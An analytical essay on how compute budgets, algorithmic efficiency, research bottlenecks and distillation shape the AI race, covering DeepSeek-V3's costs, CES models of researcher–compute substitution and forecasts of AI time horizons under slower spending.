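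Savings from either algorithms or data help a lab on a tight budget, but it matters more whether they continue. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suspect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many of these savings depend on growing compute. For a lab at the frontier, efficiency gains of 3× to 10× a year are a reasonable working range. Higher rates mostly describe how fast other developers can follow.

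### What a smaller budget still buys

Cheaper training has two effects, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. Training a model to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a more capable model than before.

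Suppose software progress is 10× a year. A capability that costs $1 billion today will cost $100 million in a year, so many more companies will be able to afford it. But a lab that still has $1 billion will have ten times the effective compute and can go well beyond that capability. If its budget falls to $500 million, it will still have five times the effective compute it has today. In general,

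growth in effective compute = efficiency gain × (new budget ÷ old budget)

| Efficiency gain in a year | Cost of a $1 billion capability a year later | Effective compute with the same budget | Effective compute with half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $500 million | 2× | 1× |
| 3× | $333 million | 3× | 1.5× |
| 10× | $100 million | 10× | 5× |

If training efficiency doubles each year, a lab that loses half its budget could train a model only as capable as it could have the year before. With a tenfold yearly improvement, it would have to lose nine-tenths of its budget to make no progress. These figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same pace after the cut, but a lab with less money can run fewer experiments, which could slow that improvement.

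Even with a 10× efficiency gain, a lab that halved its compute spending would progress much more slowly than frontier labs are used to. It would end the year with five times the effective compute it started with, while a lab that tripled its spending, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, would end with 30 times. That is 2.3 doublings compared with 4.9, so the lab with the smaller budget would advance a little less than half as fast.

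The same arithmetic shows how much time money can buy. If two labs have steady budgets and equally good software, the poorer one reaches each capability later by

delay in years = ln(richer budget ÷ poorer budget) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Faster software progress shortens the lead that a richer lab can buy. If it makes training 10× cheaper each year, a lab with half its rival's budget is 3.6 months behind, and a lab with a tenth is a year behind. At 3× a year, the delays are about 7.6 months and 25 months.

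### When every lab gets the same gain

If every dollar suddenly buys ten times as much effective compute, lab 1's chance of winning the lottery contest becomes

10 × s1 ÷ (10 × s1 + 10 × s2) = s1 ÷ (s1 + s2)

As training gets cheaper, a lab that has run short of money will build better models but will be no more likely to win the race. Cheaper training does bring AGI closer, though. If AGI requires a fixed amount of effective compute, and the amount a dollar buys grows 10× a year, a lab that can afford a hundredth of it today could afford all of it in two years on the same budget. A spending limit that applies to every lab would then delay AGI but not prevent it.

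Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead because improvements that let a smaller developer match last year's best model also let the leader build a better one. The smaller developer catches up only if the leader has nothing left to gain, as with software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. They also point out that where developers compete directly, even a small advantage in performance can bring a large reward. A race in which the first lab to reach AGI gets the entire reward would be an extreme case.

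The odds change if a lab keeps an improvement to itself. A lab with half its rival's budget has a one-in-three chance of winning the contest, but a secret method that doubled its efficiency would make the odds even. Labs have become more secretive as the stakes have risen. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing about how it designed and trained GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their researchers may be able to use earlier or more cheaply than outsiders can.

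Better methods can make up for a lot of money, at least in small models. Mertens and colleagues estimated that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. But they also found large differences within companies. After they adjusted for release date and developer, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times more efficiently than one near the bottom. A lab that can't match its rivals' spending may get ahead through better methods, but it can't count on doing so again with its next model.

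### What DeepSeek-V3 really cost

The best-known test of these ideas came in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. The company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours, equal to 2,000 chips running for about 58 days, and cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Shares in AI companies fell sharply, and some commentators predicted that labs would spend less on compute.

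The $5.6 million covers only V3's own training, not earlier research, trial runs, staff, data or the upfront cost of the chips. If the final run took a tenth of research compute spending, as final runs did at OpenAI in 2024, DeepSeek would have spent about $56 million on research compute. Its actual proportion may be quite different. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not so different from that of American AI labs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

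Amodei also argued that V3's training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, as DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions* reports. He estimated that the cost of a given capability had been falling about 4× a year, so a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. V3 was weaker than those models, and he counted that as another factor of two, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so his account is not neutral. But his assumed rate of 4× a year is modest compared with most estimates published since.

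V3 looks more remarkable beside Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI noted that V3 performed at least as well with about a tenth of the compute. Meta had released the Llama model only five months earlier, so the same pace over a full year would be an efficiency gain of about 250×. A commenter on Scher's analysis said Meta had made up for inefficient methods with extra compute, which, if true, explains part of the gap. Compared with the best American models, V3 was a good example of ordinary progress.

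V3 also shows both effects of cheaper training. The access effect appeared when a company outside the leading group came close to the frontier for a modest sum. But Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations to improve performance even in the largest training runs. Richer labs could use them to build better models on their existing budgets, or to justify larger budgets.

### Whether efficiency lowers total spending

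Shortly after R1 came out, Epoch AI argued that efficiency would increase total spending on AI compute. Better methods raise the performance a lab can expect from a large training run, so the run is more worth paying for. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers buy more of them, especially if AI can replace other things they pay for, such as human labor.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI thought the comparison misleading because greater efficiency often doesn't have this effect. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money.

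The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things as AI gets cheaper. While AI is a small part of the economy, an elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.5%. Spending is price times quantity, so

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

If the price falls tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5, people use about 32 times as much AI and spend about three times as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use about three times as much, and spending falls by two-thirds. Spending stays the same when the elasticity is one.

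The elasticity can also change as a technology matures. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. For decades spending rose as prices fell, and by 2000 computers accounted for about 1% of GDP, up from almost nothing in 1959. After the dot-com boom collapsed, their share of the economy shrank even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's explanation is that buyers already had enough computers, much as someone with one cell phone gains little from a second.

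AI could go the same way if it remains a better chatbot, because eventually everyone who wants one will have one. Epoch AI expected spending to keep rising because AI might instead do the work of employees. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP, while computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% in early 2025, so there would be room for a hundredfold increase. This forecast depends on much the same belief about AGI that makes labs want to race, so someone who doubts that AI will replace many workers has less reason to expect spending to keep growing.

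So far, spending has risen, as Epoch AI predicted. After the DeepSeek scare of early 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills kept growing severalfold a year, so the prediction that efficiency would soon shrink them was wrong. But the figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Revenue was also rising quickly, investors were willing to lend, and a shortage of chips had pushed up the price of renting them by the spring of 2026. Labs might have spent even more if their methods had improved more slowly.

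### Wanting to spend more and being able to

Cheaper training can make a lab want to spend more, but it doesn't give the lab more money. In the lottery contest, an efficiency gain that all labs share doesn't change how much they want to spend. Two equal labs would still choose to spend V/4 each, because an extra dollar adds as much to a lab's chance of winning as it did before. They would want to spend more if the gain convinced them that the prize was larger or closer, but a lab already at its spending limit couldn't do so.

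More efficient training raises the limit only if it brings in more money from customers or investors. Revenue can rise despite lower prices if cheaper and better AI sells well enough. A strong new model may also persuade investors to put up more. Epoch AI's argument would hold for OpenAI or Anthropic only if efficiency brought in money in at least one of these ways.

But the access effect can reduce a lab's revenue by bringing in competitors. If training costs fall 10× a year, a rival can match a $1 billion model for $100 million after one year and $10 million after two. Suppose the original lab earns $100 million a month from the model, after running costs, until a cheaper equivalent appears. It needs ten months to recover its $1 billion. If the equivalent arrives after six months and takes all the profit, the lab loses $400 million. Investors who expected this would offer less money for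 the next model, even if better methods had given the lab more reason to build it.

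## How far research can go with less compute

A lab that has to cut back on experiments may improve its methods more slowly just when it depends on them most. The size of the slowdown depends on whether researchers can find good ideas through small experiments and whether those ideas are worth much without large training runs.

### Improvements that grow with compute

A scale-dependent innovation is an algorithmic improvement whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. To find out how much past progress was of this kind, Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design that Transformers replaced. They trained small versions of both, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and recorded how prediction error fell as compute rose. They also reversed several changes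 made to the Transformer since 2017 to see how much each had contributed.

To reach one fairly high level of error, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformers got there with roughly 10^15 and 3×10^16 operations, which is very little by frontier standards. The fitted curves imply that

Transformer's gain is proportional to (LSTM's compute)^0.28

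so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The later changes to the Transformer mostly gave gains below 2×, and these stayed about the same across the sizes in the experiment. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them all, including the switch from the LSTM, gives 21.7×, but together they came to only 7.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. That is about 100,000 times the compute of their own largest runs.

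| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The second row is a change in how labs divide training compute between model size and data. A 2020 rule favored larger models, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data equally. The choice matters a lot in large runs but little in small ones. The effects of this change and the switch to the Transformer both depend on the size of the run, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

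The total is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller than estimated, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research nonprofit Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency at the scales actually used for training rose 21,400×, doubling about every 7 months. For a lab that never went beyond 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155×, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155× came from the Transformer,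 so a lab that already had Transformers and stayed at that scale would have gained very little.

The real dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues counted a fixed 2× gain for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. But Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 operations and 20× at 10^20, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a small model succeeds too rarely to learn much from its successes, but nobody has measured this well.

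Innovations that help more at larger scale favor labs with more compute. Suppose one lab has twice its rival's compute and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Matching the larger lab's new results with LSTMs would take about 2.6 times as much compute as matching its rival's, up from 2 times before the switch. The rival could still close the gap by doubling its compute.

Better training data may help a lab with little money more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same period, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Better data cut the compute needed by 12×, and better model design cut it by 3.7×. A lab can test a dataset with little compute by training small models on it. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because large models can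 learn even from mediocre text. The combined gain from data and model design was only 1.57× a year, about half the usual estimate for pre-training. One explanation they give is that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

### Finding large gains with small experiments

An innovation that helps mainly at large scale can still take little compute to discover. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, examined which major advances needed large amounts of compute. Its classification is based mostly on published results.

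| Innovation | What it does | Estimated gain in training | Depends on large compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compares all tokens in a text at once | 20–50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | None | Yes |
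| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of tokens better | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalization | Keeps numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.67× | No |
| FlashAttention | Moves data around the chip more efficiently | None in operations, but 2–4× faster | No |

The team then used two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to test all of these except the Transformer itself and mixture of experts. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made training less efficient in the smaller model and were close to neutral in the larger one. The last three innovations in the table together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model.

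These tests are weak evidence. The gain from the last three innovations fell to 1.8× in the larger model, which is odd because they are supposed to work equally well at any scale. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the unmodified model at the larger size, yet the paper scores it as less efficient, which conflicts with its own definition. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run, so a test of training efficiency can't measure its main benefit.

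Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, concluded from the XLab study that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that this was false. The Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose final runs used around 10^19 operations, about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. One H100 GPU at 35% utilization could complete a run of that size in eight hours, for about $16 at $2 an hour.

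The commenter argued that the main question is whether small tests can predict large gains. Researchers can train a new design at several small sizes, plot its error against compute, and extend the line. A design that looks worse at every size they have the compute to test may still improve faster than the old one as compute increases. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with about a thousandth of its compute. Another commenter doubted that OpenAI had foreseen the disappointing performance of GPT-4.5, a later and much larger model.

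The LSTM experiments took only a few days on eight chips to show that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but a modest error in the slopes changed the estimated total by a factor of 70. A lab with little money could use small tests to decide which ideas deserve a larger run, but it would still have to pay for some larger runs before basing a whole model on the results. Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size may reveal many scale-dependent gains without a frontier run, but independent researchers can't afford them.

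Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at a broader set of 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10^24 operations in 2028, or about $1.6 million of H100 time at $2 an hour.

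A lab with $1 billion a year for experiments could pay for about 600 projects of that size, but Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed ideas or later tests at larger scale. If each success followed 99 failures, each costing the same as the success, $1 billion would buy about six successes. Researchers with less compute might also stop bad experiments earlier and look for different kinds of ideas, which would get them more results for the same money.

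Small-scale work sometimes produces methods that frontier labs want. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. One of the contest's inventions, a training method called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But most of the speedup came from existing techniques. METR attributed 6.7× to techniques that participants applied directly, 3.0× to techniques they adapted, and only 1.6× to ideas that began in the contest.

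### Trading researchers for compute

A lab with fewer chips can ask its researchers to choose experiments more carefully. The LessWrong commenter who answered Josephson made a simple estimate of how much this helps. If the number and quality of researchers stay the same and progress is proportional to the square root of compute, then

slowdown in research = √(old compute ÷ new compute)

With a fifth of the compute, research would slow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A lab would need about 27 months to make the progress it used to make in a year.

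A lab with less compute may also do research more slowly, which weakens the case that cheaper training can make up for a smaller budget. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, a lab that halves its budget still has five times its old effective compute after a year. But if halving compute also slows research by a factor of √2, efficiency improves only about 5.1×, and effective compute rises to about 2.5 times its old level. At a starting rate of 3× a year, the lab's effective compute would rise only 9%. These figures assume that the lab has to find all its improvements itself.

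The square root assumes a particular balance between researchers and compute. Economists use a more general formula, called a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, in which the balance can vary:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute and labor both start at 1, and the parameter ρ determines how well one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square-root case. If ρ is positive, researchers can easily replace compute. If ρ is negative, research requires both, and a lab with fixed compute can't exceed a certain pace however many researchers it hires.

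| ρ | Slowdown with a fifth of the compute | Labor needed to restore the old pace | Fastest possible pace with the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.8 times | 2.2× | No limit |
| 0 | 2.2 times | 5× | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.4 times | 11× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.5 times | About 350× | 6× |
| −1 | 3 times | Impossible | 2× |

Losing four-fifths of the compute does similar immediate damage in every row. The rows differ much more in whether a lab could make up for the loss by adding researchers. With a ρ of zero, it would need five times as many researchers, which might be possible, but with a ρ of −0.4 it would need about 350 times as many.

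Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers and compute can replace each other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, a lab should switch heavily toward compute when it becomes cheap relative to wages. Labs did switch, and the first estimate gave a ρ of about 0.61, which implies good substitutes. But experiments may have to get larger as frontier models do. When they instead measured how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run with its compute, they estimated that researchers could hardly replace experiments at all.

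Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on most labs' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year suggest that OpenAI spent far more on experiments and other research than on final training runs. A fixed ratio also assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number.

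Compute may be a strong bottleneck because researchers need it to test their ideas. Epoch AI has pointed to US manufacturing, where one estimate of how easily workers and machines can replace each other corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could speed it up at most sixfold without more chips.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck:

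- Factory studies usually cover small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and say nothing about workers becoming much smarter or faster.
- Over longer periods, firms reorganize around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero.
- Better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so a lab with fixed compute can run more of them at a given capability.
- Researchers have many ways to improve AI, and can turn to those that need less compute.

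Davidson also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments can't be the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell each year, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. But it doesn't show that progress would continue if total compute fell, because labs' total research compute was growing throughout.

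Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a lab would need 5 to 11 times as much research labor to make up for losing four-fifths of its compute. Davidson also gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI research could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year on existing hardware. If so, a lab that had automated research could be far less limited by money than one would expect from its budget. The reasons for expecting a weaker bottleneck are plausible but mostly untested, and the estimate is tentative.

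### When AI systems do the research

A lab can start more copies of an AI system in minutes, far faster than it could hire as many human experts. But each copy needs chips, so a lab short of compute can run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that progress could stall for lack of compute for any of three uses: running AI researchers, testing their ideas or training the next model. It could also stall for lack of people to do the work AI still can't.

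The LessWrong commenter extended the square-root estimate to fully automated research. Doubling the number of AI researchers helps less than doubling their speed, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one another. The estimate therefore gives the number of AI researchers an exponent of 0.25 and experiments an exponent of 0.5:

pace = (compute for AI researchers)^0.25 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

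Under this formula, a lab gets the most research done by using a third of its research compute for AI researchers and the rest for experiments. If its total compute fell to a fifth, research would be 5^0.75, or about 3.3 times, slower, compared with 2.2 times for a lab that kept its human researchers. The commenter rounded the figure up to 3.5. Automation may make research much faster at any given budget, but it also makes the pace more sensitive to compute, because a cut then reduces the work of the researchers as well as the experiments.

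Software progress can offset some of a loss of compute by reducing the amount needed to run each AI researcher. If that amount kept falling 2.5× a year, the rate in Tadepalli, a lab that lost four-fifths of its compute could run its original number of AI researchers again after 21 months. It might still be unable to run as many experiments as before. Tadepalli's model of automated research covers only the replacement of human labor by AI labor, and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

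In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI research by setting AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400. The better agents found some improvements more cheaply, then stopped finding new ones. People were better value above a certain budget, which varied by model but was at most $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs.

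METR's setup probably wasted compute, because it gave the agents continuous access to four machines full of H100s. The cost estimate for people also covers only their labor, which makes them look cheaper. The best agents tested, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are several releases old, so newer ones may remain worthwhile at much larger budgets. The share of spending that went on experiments is likely to matter for longer. If experiments are 80% of the cost of AI-run research, making the AI free would save only 20%.

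### Forecasts with slower compute growth

The most direct forecast of what slower compute growth would do comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model makes three main assumptions:

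1. The time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Software progress depends on experimental compute, and ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve.
3. Experiments and training each take a fixed share of research compute.

Because ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower software progress. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, a lab has to keep increasing its experiments. From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at roughly steady rates. Together with the assumptions, this gives

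future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Growth here means the number of doublings a year. If compute growth falls from 3× to about 1.7× a year, it has roughly halved, because compute now takes two years to grow as much as it did in one. A time horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would then double about every 7.2 months. Over two years it would grow 10-fold instead of 100-fold.

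To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes that share the same algorithms, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of compute. The model predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The test supports the first assumption, although it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. It did not examine whether software progress depends on experimental compute.

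Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, the formula predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is about seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so these dates are more an illustration than a current forecast.

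Leaving out researchers changes the model's result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labor to the model, halving compute growth reduced progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But this estimate assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its usual pace. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research improve fast enough to speed up their own development, which the main model rules out by assumption.

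Progress since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the formula. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons now grow about 10× a year, compared with 3× before 2024, and METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time implies the same pace. By the formula, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount, for example from 3× to 10× a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a speedup in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models, although its data are mostly about programming and mathematics. A new way of training models seems to have increased the progress gained from a given amount of compute. Slower growth in spending would still slow progress, but another such change could hide the effect for a year or two.

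The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which is much more detailed, also gives long delays. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. With the settings of one of its developers, automated coding arrives in 2030. When another developer stopped the growth of experimental and training compute at the start of 2027, it arrived in 2039. Labs in this run kept all the compute they had, so the nine-year delay came only from not adding more.

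The timing of the freeze made a great difference. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, labs in the model already had far more compute and had made most of the necessary progress, so automated coding was delayed only until March 2031. The step from automated coding to superintelligence still took about four years instead of 1.3. A funding shortage just before a breakthrough might therefore do little to delay it, but could still slow later progress.

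If compute stops growing altogether, the proportional formula predicts that exponential growth in time horizons ends, whereas the AI Futures Model predicts slower progress, sustained by more researchers and better AI coders. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labor alone can raise research effort to at most about 15 times its original level.

The exact dates depend heavily on other assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which determines whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That shift is more than twice as large as the one from the 2027 freeze.

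### Why past data can't settle the question

All these forecasts rely on a period in which compute and research staff grew while software improved. Suppose compute and software progress have each grown 3× a year, so effective compute has grown 9× a year. Software may improve at that rate because researchers keep having ideas, or only because labs keep adding compute, which lets them run larger experiments and get more from innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but they imply very different results when spending slows.

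| Growth in compute | Growth in effective compute if ideas drive software progress | Growth in effective compute if added compute drives it |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 9× | 9× |
| 1.7× a year | 5× | 3× |
| None | 3× | None |

Halving the growth of compute slows the growth of effective compute by about a quarter if ideas drive software progress, and by half if added compute drives it. The actual slowdown is probably somewhere in between. Barnett's finding that innovations use more compute each year is ambiguous in the same way, because researchers may have needed larger experiments or may just have used the chips they had.

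Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations by holding compute fixed while the algorithms change. The LSTM comparison and Patel and Han's study both did this and found slower progress than the usual estimates, which favors the view that added compute matters a great deal. But both used training runs far smaller than a frontier lab's, and neither tested what researchers would invent with less compute. A lab could test this by giving similar teams different compute budgets for several months and comparing their results.

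DeepSeek's models improved quickly even though US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues take its V3 model as evidence that better algorithms can make up for scarce hardware. But they also classify several of V3's most important methods as depending on large compute, and DeepSeek could learn from labs that had many more chips. Its success therefore can't show how fast research would go if every lab had to cut back at once.

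## Staying in the race by copying the leaders

Many developers with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic stay only a few months behind them. The leaders spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas are worth using, and a follower that already knows the results can skip much of the search.

### How methods reach the followers

The cheapest way to copy the leaders is to use what they publish. Developers publish papers about some of their methods, and some also release a model's weights, the finished values of its parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training. American and Chinese developers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on top of Chinese open models.

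The leading labs keep their best methods secret, but some algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences and often move between companies with researchers who change jobs, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026). Toner heads a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Hiring doesn't clearly favor the followers, though, because the leaders pay more. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

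Sometimes knowing that something works is enough to copy it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with unprecedented accuracy, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. It scored about 80% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, but the figure for o1 is a guess.

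A follower still has to work out the details and train its own model. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Developers start with a large set of questions and tasks, collect the teacher's answers, and usually discard the bad ones. They then train the student to produce similar answers. This makes the student better at the kinds of task in the set. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distills its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

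The data needed to copy a model can be cheap. DeepSeek passed many of R1's skills to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Price comparisons in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) imply that Anthropic charged $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million.

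Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but can't be used to steal a whole model. It doesn't transfer the teacher's weights. The student needs its own pre-training first, and a small student can hold only part of the teacher's knowledge. The table compares R1 with three students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition math (AIME) | Easier math (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
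|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's ability at easier math but lost most of it at competition math. Distilled models also tend to do worse when they have to recall many facts, and good benchmark scores can hide this. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also requires reinforcement learning, so the follower has to build practice environments and pay for the student's own trial and error.

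Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. One of the better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it can't explain the whole saving.

### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

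If followers skip experiments, their accounts should show it. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and compared it with a year of that spending. They counted models released in the year that began one quarter later, because labs pay for research before they release a model.

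| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Amount spent on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

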